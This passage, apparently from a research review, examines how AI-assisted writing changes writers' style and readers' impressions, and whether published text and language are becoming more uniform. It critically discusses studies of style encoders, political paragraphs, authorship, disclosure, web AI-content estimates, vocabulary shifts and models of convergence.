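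One reason is that LUAR counts things that few people would call their voice. A participant added two sentences to a draft, misspelling "another" as "anotjer" and leaving out the space after two commas. The text's similarity to the participant's unaided writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the slips, it fell to 0.70. This person never put a space after a comma when writing alone, so LUAR had detected a real habit, but the writer might well correct it before using the text.

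The gap of 1.43 is also hard to interpret. An LLM writes in much the same style each time, while one person's vows and apologies can differ a lot, so a text that mixes LLM and human writing will tend to score closer to the LLM. The AI drafts were also about 1.45 times as long as the unaided texts, and length can affect similarity scores. It would help to know how similar two unaided texts by the same person usually are. If their similarity were usually 0.6, an edited text at 0.56 would be almost as close as anyone could expect. A second style encoder also put the edited texts closer to AI writing, but it would have the same problem.

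Writers also overlook features of their own style. Few know how often they use "of" or a semicolon, and people who have heard that em dashes are a sign of AI may look for those and miss other signs.

The software detects homogenization better than writers can, because no writer can see that dozens of other people kept the same phrases. Whether a set of vows is authentic is more a matter for the person making them, since people have long read other people's poems at weddings and meant every word. Researchers would have to ask partners and friends whether the person hearing the vows would find them out of character, because neither the software nor the writer's own opinion can show that.

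### The impression a stranger gets

Strangers form an impression of a writer from a text, even though they can't compare it with the writer's usual voice. Röttger and colleagues measured these impressions in five studies of political writing, with 2,939 writers, 11,091 readers who rated paragraphs, and another 8,798 who took part in tests of trust and persuasion.

In the main study, readers who didn't know that AI was involved rated each writer's own paragraph and the AI version, which the writer had been free to edit. They rated 29 qualities, and AI changed the average rating on every one. Writers also said how acceptable they would find each change, from 0 to 100. Four of the results were:

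| AI made the writer or text seem more | Change in readers' ratings (0–100 scale) | Acceptability to writers |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clear | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| Relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also came across as more confident (+7.8) and optimistic (+9.6), and slightly less angry (−3.7). Readers were more likely to think the writers were well educated, well paid and native speakers of English. The odds of a reader guessing "native speaker" were 4.1 times as high, which would turn a 70% chance into about 91%. Writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing how their opinions, emotions or background came across.

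AI also made the writers seem more alike. Their ratings varied significantly less on 22 of the 29 qualities. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5, partly because AI raised confidence ratings by 18.3 points for writers near the bottom of the range and by 2.6 for those near the top.

These figures combine AI editing with paragraphs that the AI wrote from only the writer's rating of agreement or a few bullet points. Across the 20 qualities, each rated from 0 to 100, the average change was just over 10 points for the paragraphs the AI wrote. Editing a finished paragraph had about half that effect, with an average change of 6.0 points when the AI was asked to "improve" it and 4.8 when asked to "rewrite" it.

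Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had said about themselves, and the impressions were less accurate with AI, which is good support for calling the changes distortions. A difference in impressions alone wouldn't show this, because someone who writes awkwardly may be better informed than their paragraph suggests. In 52% of the cases where writers preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own version did.

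### Why writers keep text that misrepresents them

Writers objected to seeming more extreme, but most still preferred the AI's paragraphs, and pop-up warnings about such effects didn't change that preference. Röttger and colleagues argue that people accept some distortion in return for clearer prose, and that ignorance of the distortion is unlikely to explain their choice.

That may be right, but the warnings were a weak test of it. A writer can know that AI "tends to" make opinions seem more extreme without knowing whether the paragraph on the screen does so. Only 154–185 people received each warning, so the study could have missed a modest effect. A stronger test would be to show writers how strangers had rated their two paragraphs.

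Röttger and colleagues then tried to make the AI distort less, with 769 new writers. A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration (6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it, p = 0.08).

In their other method, they left the AI models unchanged and trained two reward models on the ratings from the main study. One predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would seem to readers. The other used the writer's bullet points to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The AI wrote ten versions, and the system picked the one with the smallest gap between the two predictions, penalising exaggeration more heavily than softening.

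This method cut the exaggeration by more than half, to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The selected paragraphs also lost about a quarter of the gains in confidence and clarity that writers liked. Readers who find a writer confident tend to find the same writer extreme (r = 0.60), so it is hard to reduce one impression without reducing the other. A company that chooses its models by what users prefer would therefore have little reason to adopt this method, even though it reduces exaggeration.

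The changed impressions may also affect readers' behavior and opinions. In one study, 802 readers could keep 20p or send some of it to a paragraph's author, knowing that the money would triple and the author could return a share. They sent 1.56p more when AI had helped with the paragraph. In another study, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than unaided ones did.

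The gains in trust and persuasion were much larger where AI had changed the impression of the writer most. Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence that this distortion, rather than AI help in general, produces the gains. A simpler explanation is that the high-distortion group probably contained more weak human paragraphs, since AI changes the impression most when the original is weak. A human editor might have made those paragraphs more persuasive too.

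### More opinionated or more neutral?

Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more opinionated. Abdulhai and colleagues, on the other hand, found more neutral essays among people who relied heavily on an LLM. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Röttger and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 100 political proposals | Whether money leads to happiness |
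| What the AI received | The writer's rating, reasons or paragraph | Whatever the writer chose to type |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| Comparison | The same person's unaided paragraph | Other people's unaided essays |
| Judge | Human readers, on a 0–100 scale | GPT-4o, choosing for, against or neutral |

The choice of model probably matters least. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are closely related, and in the study of political writing, any models that significantly shifted the same rating shifted it in the same direction.

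The task probably matters more. The political writers had already taken a position, and the AI had to express it in 100–150 words. The AI exaggerated most when it worked from bullet points. Someone who mildly supports a policy might list two reasons for it and leave out their doubts, and the AI would then write a one-sided case. An LLM that produces the standard response to each request would write a firm argument for the political task and a balanced overview for the question about money.

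This doesn't explain why GPT-5 mini softened some of the student essays on self-driving cars, which did begin with a position. But a newspaper opinion piece has more room for qualifications than a single paragraph.

The measures could also produce different results from similar texts. Human readers may have rated some writers as more extreme because their prose sounded more confident, even if their position hadn't changed. GPT-4o sorted the essays only by position, so it could still have classified a moderate view as neutral when the tone was confident.

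Both findings could be true of the same group. Suppose ten people each write a text that mildly supports a proposal, scoring 60 on a scale where 50 is neutral. If AI editing moves seven of the texts to 75 and three to 50, the average distance from neutral rises from 10 points to 17.5, and the number of neutral texts rises from zero to three.

The result for political writing is stronger evidence about AI's effect because it comes from comparing each writer with themselves, which avoids the self-selection in the essay study. Researchers could settle the matter by giving people the same question, asking a random half to record their position before using the AI, and having human readers and an LLM judge all the texts.

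### Feeling like the author

People can approve of a text without feeling that it is theirs. Psychologists call this feeling psychological ownership, as distinct from legal ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people wrote an email alone, and a business proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions. On a seven-point scale, they rated their ownership about 1 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the cover letter than for the email, although the AI offered only one sentence at a time and only on request.

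Some of that drop may come from the tasks, since people might feel less attached to a proposal than to an email anyway. Comparing people who did the same tasks avoids this problem, and those whose suggestions imitated a sample of their own writing felt 0.43 points more ownership.

Imitating a writer's style restores only part of their sense of ownership. In *Delegated Minds* (2026), an experiment with 138 people, those who wrote with an AI assistant felt less in control of the text and less invested in it, and felt that they knew it less well and that it fitted them less. This suggests that ownership depends on doing the work as well as on how the result sounds. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) supports this, since getting people to write longer prompts could make them feel more ownership of the AI's text.

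Writers' sense of ownership also depends on who writes first. In *PeerPen* (2026), volunteers who used an AI tool to answer people seeking mental health support felt like proofreaders when they edited its text. One suggested that it would be better to "write something first, and then PEERPEN cleans it up for me". At least for ownership, this favors having AI edit a person's draft over having a person edit the AI's. Professional writers interviewed for *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found AI least harmful to authenticity at an early, exploratory stage, before they had a draft.

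Writers can also feel that a text is theirs even when it no longer sounds like them. One of the five writers in *TombWriter* (2026), a very small study of fiction, said of an AI-assisted story, "Your voice/style is lost almost entirely. But it's still yours", because the premise and characters were the writer's. Other writers might disagree. Research reviewed in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) found that academic writers valued the ideas in their work most, while creative writers valued the language. A physicist may therefore be more likely than a poet to still feel like the author of a text after an LLM has rephrased every sentence.

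People may claim authorship even when they don't feel ownership. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), people wrote postcards with AI help. They tended to say the text belonged to the AI, but often named themselves as the author. In a larger follow-up, participants credited a supposed human ghostwriter more often than an AI one. Personalising the text made no difference to people's sense of ownership in this research, perhaps because the models of the time were worse at imitating a style. These findings are now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between feeling ownership and claiming authorship is still relevant to whether people tell readers they used AI.

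### What readers are told

In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people to imagine reading or writing various texts. People in the reader's role considered it more necessary to disclose AI help than people in the writer's role did. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, those in the reader's role considered disclosure even more necessary, while those in the writer's role considered it less necessary. The writer's effort made no significant difference.

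Writers have good reason not to say that they used AI. Röttger and colleagues' readers, who didn't know about the AI, trusted people more when it had helped them write. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports experiments in which readers rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped with it, because it seemed less authentic. Several attempts to reduce this penalty failed. The two studies concern different kinds of writing, but they suggest that many readers like AI's changes to a text as long as they don't know an AI made them.

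Even writers who want to disclose their use of AI may not remember where they used it. In a preregistered experiment with 184 people, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (*The AI Memory Gap*, 2025) found that participants misremembered which ideas and texts they had produced with AI.

Disclosure rules don't guarantee much detail either. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. One statement, which said an LLM had helped with rephrasing, grammar and flow, appeared word for word in 95 submissions.

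## Is published writing becoming more alike?

Researchers know which texts had AI help in an experiment, but they seldom know this about published writing, because many writers don't disclose it. They have to infer it from the text, usually with a detector, a program that estimates whether an LLM wrote a passage. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text as AI-written.

Comparing texts from before and after ChatGPT's release is also risky, because a website's topics, rules and contributors change over the same years. ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once, so it is hard to find a similar group of writers who never had access to it.

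Studies of published writing measure three things that are easy to confuse: how much text AI wrote or edited, how often people use words typical of AI text, and how much texts by different writers differ from each other. Only a decrease in these differences is homogenization, and they are the hardest of the three to measure.

### How much of the web involves AI

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), ran almost 500,000 English-language webpages through an AI detector called Open Pangram. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Many of the pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*.

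In a larger study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages and estimated that the overall share was about 24% in August 2026. They also used Open Pangram, with another detector for English pages, but corrected the results for the detectors' mistakes.

Such a correction can make a big difference. Let *p* be the true share of AI pages, *s* the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. The detector then flags *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all pages, which gives:

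*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of all pages, and *f*, the share of human-written pages it wrongly flags, is 1%. The true share of AI-written pages is about 10% if the detector catches 90% of them, but about 18% if it catches only half.

The detector would have to miss about 60% of AI pages to explain the whole gap between Pew's 10% and the 24% estimate, so other differences probably contribute. Visokay and colleagues may count more of the lightly edited pages, and they weight their sample to match the whole archive that both studies drew on. Including other languages can't explain the gap, because AI text is more common on English pages.

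False alarms matter most where AI use is rare. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In the 2026 samples, it flagged 9.4% of .com pages, a clear increase, but only 0.8% of .gov pages. The .gov figure represents about five pages out of 669 and may be no more than the detector's normal error rate.

People probably encounter less AI text than these shares suggest. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the web's least-connected sites, such as those of small businesses, but on 11.6% of pages from the most-connected ones, which include WordPress.org and the Internet Archive.

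At this level of use, AI could even be making the web more varied. In the earlier invented example of partial use, the group's variance would be about 12% higher if 24% of its members accepted the AI's edits than if none did.

### The words that AI favours

Researchers can also look for words that suddenly become more common, by comparing how often each word appears with what its earlier trend predicted. If the trend predicts that 5% of research abstracts will contain at least one of these words, but 15% do, then something new has affected at least 10% of abstracts. The true share may be higher, because an LLM can edit an abstract without adding any of those words.

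Kobak and colleagues applied this idea to more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that authors had used an LLM on at least 13.5% of those from 2024, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). That minimum holds only if the extra words came from LLMs. If people have picked up the words and now use them unaided, the true share could be lower.

The words that suggest AI use change over time. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) covers all 44 volumes of papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23 in the same years. The drop in "delve" doesn't show that CHI authors stopped using AI, since they may have learned to delete the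 word, or newer models may use it less.

Papers quoting chatbots do not fully explain the 2024 rise. "Delve" was almost as common in papers that did not mention language models in their abstract or introduction (0.59) as in those that did (0.76).

Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes roughly doubled on webpages published since ChatGPT's release, from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in 2026. Over the same period, the rate of 27 words and phrases that AI favours, such as "tapestry" and "crucial", rose from 11.9 to 26.0. Most of this rise happened in 2023, when the rate reached 21.4, and the rate has barely changed since early 2024. The starting figure comes from pages that were at most a few months old, so it may reflect an unusual sample.

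None of these counts shows that writers have become more alike. If the share of writers who use "delve" rises from 2% to 20%, the chance that one of two randomly chosen writers uses it and the other doesn't rises from 4% to 32%. That chance starts to fall only once more than half of writers use the word. Until then, a new word can add variety even if everyone who adopts it gets it from the same LLM.

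### AI's words in speech

People have also started to say some of these words more often. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a study by Yakura and colleagues of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. The frequency of words that ChatGPT overuses, including "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after its release. The researchers attribute the rise to ChatGPT based on a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison series that estimates how often the words would have been used without ChatGPT.

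Some of those speakers may have been reading from a script that an LLM had edited. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) reduced this problem by using 22.1 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. They found a moderate but significant increase in words associated with LLMs after 2022, and no consistent change in their synonyms. A change in topic would probably have raised the synonyms too, so this is fairly good evidence that people's own word choices have shifted.

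How the words reached the speakers is less clear. Someone might learn "delve" from a chatbot, an LLM-edited article or another podcast guest. People on technology podcasts probably use LLMs more than most, so the change may be much smaller elsewhere. Both studies measure vocabulary, and neither shows that speakers now sound more alike.

### Variety before and after ChatGPT

The most direct test of variety is Sourati and colleagues' analysis of published writing. They collected 80,238 arXiv abstracts on computational linguistics and computer vision, 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, and 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local news sites in the United States. They scored each text on the complexity measures they later used in their rewriting experiment, then calculated how much the scores varied within each month from January 2018.

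The first analysis fits one straight line to variety in the months before ChatGPT's release and another to variety in the months after. This allows variety to jump or drop at the release and to rise or fall at a different rate afterward.

A Granger causality test then checks whether past AI use helps predict variety. It compares a forecast based on past variety alone with one that also uses the share of texts flagged by Binoculars, a detector of unusually predictable text. If the second forecast is significantly better, AI use has some predictive value.

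| | arXiv abstracts | Reddit stories | Local news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data end | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2023 |
| Trend in variance before release | −0.0008 | −0.0002 (not significant) | +0.0003 |
| Immediate change at release | −0.04 (not significant) | +0.42 (not significant) | −1.41 |
| Trend in variance after release | −0.0022 | −0.0023 | −0.0019 |
| p-value for the change in trend | < .001 | < .001 | .049 |
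| Does past AI use improve the forecast? | Yes (p = .036) | Yes (p = .002) | No (p = .114) |

Each trend after release is the sum of two published coefficients. The coefficients appear to be in standardised units per day, so they show that the trend changed but not what percentage of the variety disappeared.

Variety fell faster after ChatGPT's release in all three collections, as one would expect if people gradually adopted a tool that makes writing more uniform. In the arXiv abstracts, it had already been falling, and it fell nearly three times as fast after the release. In the Reddit and local news collections, it had not declined significantly before the release.

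In their discussion, Sourati and colleagues also describe a sharp drop when ChatGPT was released, but it was significant only in local news. That drop is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because reporters would have had to adopt it in large numbers within weeks, while the other two groups showed no such effect. A change in what Patch published or who wrote for it seems a more likely cause, though the paper doesn't test for one.

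The forecasts are weaker evidence than the table suggests. The test shows whether including AI use improves a forecast, but not whether variety falls or rises as AI use grows. For Reddit, the researchers used 20 months of past values for both series. That left only 62 months of data to estimate 41 numbers, so the model could easily fit noise.

The delay is also puzzling. An AI-written story posted in March affects the variety of March's stories, so the link between AI use and variety should be strongest within the same month. Sourati and colleagues suggest that the long lag on Reddit reflects slower adoption there. But slow adoption would delay both the rise in AI stories and the fall in variety, so it doesn't explain the 20 months between them.

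The local news forecast had only 8 degrees of freedom, so it was unlikely to detect an effect. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards may have protected news writing, but the test's failure to find an effect is poor evidence of that. Local newspapers do seem to use AI. An audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, described by Visokay and colleagues, found AI use in about 9% of the articles, mostly at small local outlets.

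### Other reasons for a change in trend

The analysis assumes that without ChatGPT, variety would have continued along its earlier straight-line trend. Liu and Shu show that this assumption can lead to detecting a change that didn't happen. They simulated two groups whose comments came from the same pool. One group's comments got shorter in 2019 and 2020 and then stayed the same length, and nothing changed in December 2022. An analysis much like that of Sourati and colleagues still found a significant break at that date in 55% of runs with DeBERTa embeddings, because the trend line extended a decline that had already stopped.

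Sourati and colleagues measured complexity without embeddings, but their scores also depend on text length, and their methods don't control for it. The average scores rose after ChatGPT's release, and the share of distinct words can't exceed 100%, so the rise in the average may explain part of the fall in variance.

A shift in topic may also have made the arXiv abstracts more alike. Many researchers in computational linguistics and computer vision began studying LLMs after 2022, and abstracts on the same subject may have similar vocabulary and sentence structure whoever writes them.

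A useful check would be to remove every text the detector flagged and recalculate the variance. If the steeper decline disappeared, AI text would be the likely cause. If it remained, either the detector had missed a lot of AI editing or something else had caused the decline.

Liu and Shu found that text length completely explained an apparent convergence on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On two of its technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, the similarity of answers, as measured by the DeBERTa encoder, jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after November 2022. The answers had also grown longer, from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. When the researchers replaced each answer with a random one of nearly the same length, similarity jumped even more, by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations. After accounting for length, they found no increase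 in uniformity on the technical sites with any encoder.

Online writing can also converge without AI. In the Reddit forum r/AskConservatives, the distance between the average embeddings of left-wing and right-wing users' comments fell by 88% between 2019 and 2022, after adjusting for length. It stopped falling before ChatGPT was released, but researchers who compared only 2019 with 2024 might well have attributed the change to AI. Liu and Shu don't know why the two groups converged.

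### Richer vocabulary, similar writers

Two studies looked for homogenization in published text and didn't find it. Both relied mainly on the variety of words within each text. Word variety is useful for describing how prose has changed, but it can increase while writers become more alike, as it did in van Nuenen's rewritten stories.

*Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 30,000 online news articles from 2018 with a similar number from 2024. Words that LLMs use especially often rose from 0.23% to 0.35% of the text. Two measures of lexical diversity barely changed, and a third, MTLD, rose by 19%. Because the study compares only two years, it can't show whether the changes began before ChatGPT. The researchers also doubt that their measures of diversity can detect homogenization across a large collection of articles.

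Kosch and colleagues studied the full text of 14,262 CHI papers over a much longer period. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, MTLD also rose by 19%, and the papers became much harder to read. Their reading-ease score fell from 29.4 to 22.3, the largest change between consecutive three-year periods. Much of the drop came from longer words, which seem to have started becoming more common in 2021 or 2022. The first CHI papers that could have been written with ChatGPT's help appeared in 2024, so AI may have sped up the change but probably didn't start it. Signs of researchers' first languages also began to fade from abstracts before ChatGPT was released.

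A change of topic doesn't explain the new style. A program using only function words could distinguish papers from 2021–2023 from those published in 2024–2026 with a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored only 0.58 on the same comparison around 2014. This is strong evidence that CHI's style shifted, but a field's style can shift without its authors' writing becoming more alike.

To test this more directly, Kosch and colleagues took 25 papers from each year and counted the four-word sequences that appeared in at least two of them. At first, the most widely shared phrases of 2020 came from the publisher's copyright notice, which some volumes included in the text of nearly every paper and others did not.

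With the notices removed, the share of such sequences stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% for about a decade. It rose to 0.42–0.45% from 2021 to 2025, then fell to 0.39% in 2026. The researchers doubt that AI caused the increase, because it started three years too early and ended when AI use was probably at its highest.

That is a fair reading of the phrase counts, and it makes CHI the best counterexample to the decline that Sourati and colleagues found. But the counts only capture exact repetition. Two papers can have the same sentence rhythm, open paragraphs the same way and favor long nouns without sharing many four-word phrases. The evidence for a return to normal also comes from a single year. A better test of whether CHI authors have converged would use a style encoder to measure how far apart individual papers are, after adjusting for length.

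Writing may also become more alike in form without becoming more alike in ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined code that people had submitted and found that it became more alike in syntax after ChatGPT's release, but not noticeably more alike in meaning. For example, programmers often have to pick an arbitrary number, called a seed, to make random results repeatable. After ChatGPT's release, they rapidly converged on 42. Code has stricter conventions than prose, so the same may not be true of essays.

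### What AI-written peer reviews look for

AI text in peer reviews might affect decisions. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, where a detector had classed 21% of roughly 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. They compared 18,000 reviews of about 9,000 papers, each of which had at least one review classed as AI-generated and at least one that was not. Because both kinds of review covered the same papers, differences between them can't be explained by AI reviewers getting better papers.

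According to the abstract, scores in the AI reviews were a full point higher, but the results section gives averages of 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a difference of 0.3 points. The paper reports this as 10%, but it is about 7%. If an LLM wrote one of a submission's four reviews, a difference of 0.3 would raise its average score by less than 0.08. That could matter for a borderline submission, but for few others.

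The reviews also stressed different criteria. Human reviewers were 58% more likely than AI to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to mention its relevance. AI was 136% more likely to discuss reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to discuss scalability (whether a method would work on larger problems). These percentages are relative, so the differences can sound bigger than they are. About 17% of human reviews praised clarity, compared with roughly 12–13% of AI reviews.

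Reviewers who have an LLM write their reviews may be busier or less expert than those who don't, so they might have given different scores and reasons even without one. GPT-4o also identified the strengths and weaknesses in each review, and it may detect a point more easily when an LLM has stated it in standard terms.

The comparison measures how AI and human reviews differ on average, but doesn't show whether AI reviews are more like one another than human reviews are. To find out, researchers could take papers with two AI reviews and papers with two human ones, and count how often each pair raised the same points. Conferences ask several people to review each paper partly so that one will notice what another missed. If two reviewers both paste the paper into an LLM, they may both ask for more experiments on reproducibility and both overlook the same mistake in a proof.

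## Could AI-assisted writing shift a culture's language and values?

If many reviewers in a field use LLMs, the qualities that LLMs rate highly in a paper could become what researchers expect of good work, even when they review without one. Some researchers think a whole culture's language and values could change in a similar way. Sourati and colleagues make the broadest case for this in their 2026 *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* review of LLMs' homogenizing effects.

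The argument has four steps:

1. Many people use the same few LLMs.
2. Those LLMs lean in similar directions.
3. People adopt some of the wording and ideas that they read in an LLM's text or accept into their own.
4. Developers train new LLMs on what people write under this influence, which preserves the lean or strengthens it.

A few companies' LLMs almost certainly serve most users. LLMs from different companies give similar answers, though the similarity is smaller than it first seemed. There is good evidence that people pick up words from LLMs, and that biased assistants shift people's attitudes at least briefly. The last step in the argument, that people's AI-influenced writing makes later LLMs narrower, has the weakest support. Recent training text probably contains a lot of LLM output, but there is little direct evidence of this narrowing.

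Sourati and colleagues argue that this loop could narrow people's perspectives and reasoning as well as their language. As an example of what could be lost, they cite research in which Menominee children, who are Native American, often grouped animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat, while European American children tended to use taxonomic categories. LLMs usually reason in explicit, linear steps, and Sourati and colleagues worry that users will come to see this as the correct way to think. That is plausible, but they list the long-term effects on reasoning as an open question because researchers have not yet tracked users' reasoning over time.

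Research shows that people soften their accents when speaking to voice assistants. People therefore adapt their language to a machine while using it, but a cultural change would require them to keep speaking or writing that way afterwards.

### Words that stay after the chat

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adopt a chatbot's words in their own speech. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures aloud, without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The researchers chose at random which word each person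 saw, so people's existing preferences can't explain the difference. Only 15 of the 496 noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Three minutes is a short delay, and copying is a normal part of conversation. People copy the words of human partners about as much as an LLM's. Two friends who copy each other become more alike but may grow less like everyone else. But millions of people talk to the same LLM, and those who copy it become more like one another.

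The experiment helps explain why words that ChatGPT overuses became more common in unscripted podcasts. Other languages may also be affected. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words overused by GPT-4.1 had become more common in news articles, while matched words had not. But journalists may have used LLMs to write some of those articles, so this is weaker evidence that people have changed their own vocabulary.

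### A model of how styles converge

Thejaswi and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when people use an LLM again and again. Each writer has a current style *p*, a preferred style *r* that never changes, and a level of conformity λ between 0 and 1. The LLM has a style *q*. Each style is a frequency distribution, like the rates of "but" and "however" in the earlier example. After each use of the LLM, the writer's style becomes:

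new *p* = (1 − α) × *p* + α × [(1 − λ) × *r* + λ × *q*]

The part in square brackets is the writer's target, a mix of their own preference and the LLM's style, and α sets how quickly they move toward it. With α = 0.1, a writer covers about 90% of the distance in 22 rounds.

The two writers from before prefer "but" and "however" at rates of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). If both have a conformity of 0.5 and use an LLM with a style of (0.9, 0.1), the first writer ends up halfway between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.1), at (0.85, 0.15). The second moves much further, to (0.55, 0.45), because their style was so different from the LLM's.

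Now suppose the developer keeps retraining the LLM on what these two people write. Its style drifts from (0.9, 0.1) to the average of theirs, (0.5, 0.5), and the writers settle on either side of that point:

| | First writer | Second writer | Gap in use of "but" | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No LLM | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.278 |
| Fixed LLM | (0.85, 0.15) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.30 | 0.080 |
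| Retrained LLM | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.35, 0.65) | 0.30 | 0.066 |
| Personalised LLMs | (0.725, 0.275) | (0.275, 0.725) | 0.45 | 0.151 |

The gap halves whether or not the LLM is retrained. The Jensen-Shannon divergence differs slightly between the two cases because it depends on where two distributions lie as well as on how far apart they are. Retraining changes the style that people gather around, but when everyone conforms equally, it doesn't bring them any closer together. The feedback loop can make homogenization worse, however, when people differ in how much they conform. In simulations of 100 such writers, a retrained LLM left less diversity than a fixed one.

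In the last row of the table, each writer has a separate LLM that learns partly from that person's text and partly from everyone's. If ρ is the share of the new training text that is the writer's own, the original gap is multiplied by (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ). The table uses ρ = 2/3, which preserves three-quarters of the gap. With ρ = 1, each LLM eventually learns its user's preferred style and the whole gap remains. In the simulations, diversity was about three times as high with full personalisation as with none (0.171 versus 0.057).

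Because *r* never changes, the model describes a narrowing that happens once and then stops. Cultural change usually continues because young people form their preferences from what they read and hear. Suppose two new writers adopt as their own preferences the styles that the first pair reached with the retrained LLM, and also conform by half. The gap would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, and a third pair would reduce it to 0.075. Thejaswi and colleagues do not model generations, so this extends their argument and is not one of their results.

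### Why people may conform too much

People can choose how much to conform, so Thejaswi and colleagues also ask what level is in a writer's interest. Conforming makes a text easier to read, which is worth *b*. It also takes the text away from the writer's preferred style, at a cost of *c*. Finally, writers value being different from one another, by an amount θ. If everyone has the same values, each writer does best by choosing:

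λ = (*b* − θ) / (*b* − θ + *c*)

The group as a whole would do best with:

λ = (*b* − 2θ) / (*b* − 2θ + *c*)

If the top of either fraction is negative, the best λ is zero. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and θ = 1, each writer chooses a conformity of 0.5, which halves every difference between writers, but the group would be better off if nobody conformed.

The group's formula contains 2θ because a difference between two writers benefits both of them. When one writer conforms, both that writer and everyone they differed from become less distinctive. Writers consider their own loss but not the loss to others. If nobody valued being different, θ would be zero, the two formulas would match, and conformity would simply be a useful standard.

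This model explains how sensible choices could lead to too much sameness, but two of its assumptions are doubtful. The formulas assume that each writer differs from the LLM in a way unrelated to how the others differ, so they don't apply directly to the two writers above. The model also treats a writer who refuses to conform as less distinctive when others conform, because the average distance between styles shrinks. In practice, one plain, odd cover letter may stand out more when the other fifty sound the same. If so, the reward for being different would rise as writing became more uniform, which would limit the convergence. Nobody has measured *b*, *c* or θ for real writers.

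Thejaswi and colleagues model only style. They explicitly leave out meaning, reasoning and perspective, so their results can't be used to predict a change in values.

### From edited posts to public opinion

Value drift is a gradual change in a population's values or beliefs without anyone choosing the change itself. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) propose one way AI editing could cause it. They had nine LLMs from five families improve social media posts or write posts from short arguments, covering 13 topics in total. They told the LLMs to preserve the original's meaning and voice.

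The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with those of human texts labelled for or against. They left out posts that had switched sides, because users would be unlikely to publish them. Even so, the LLMs usually moved posts on a topic in a consistent direction, for example toward gun control and against atheism. The LLM families had largely similar biases.

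An LLM's stated opinions correlated only moderately with its edits (r = 0.41). When asked directly, the LLMs tended to favour atheism, but they edited posts in the opposite direction. Questionnaires about an LLM's politics may therefore give the wrong idea of how it changes people's writing.

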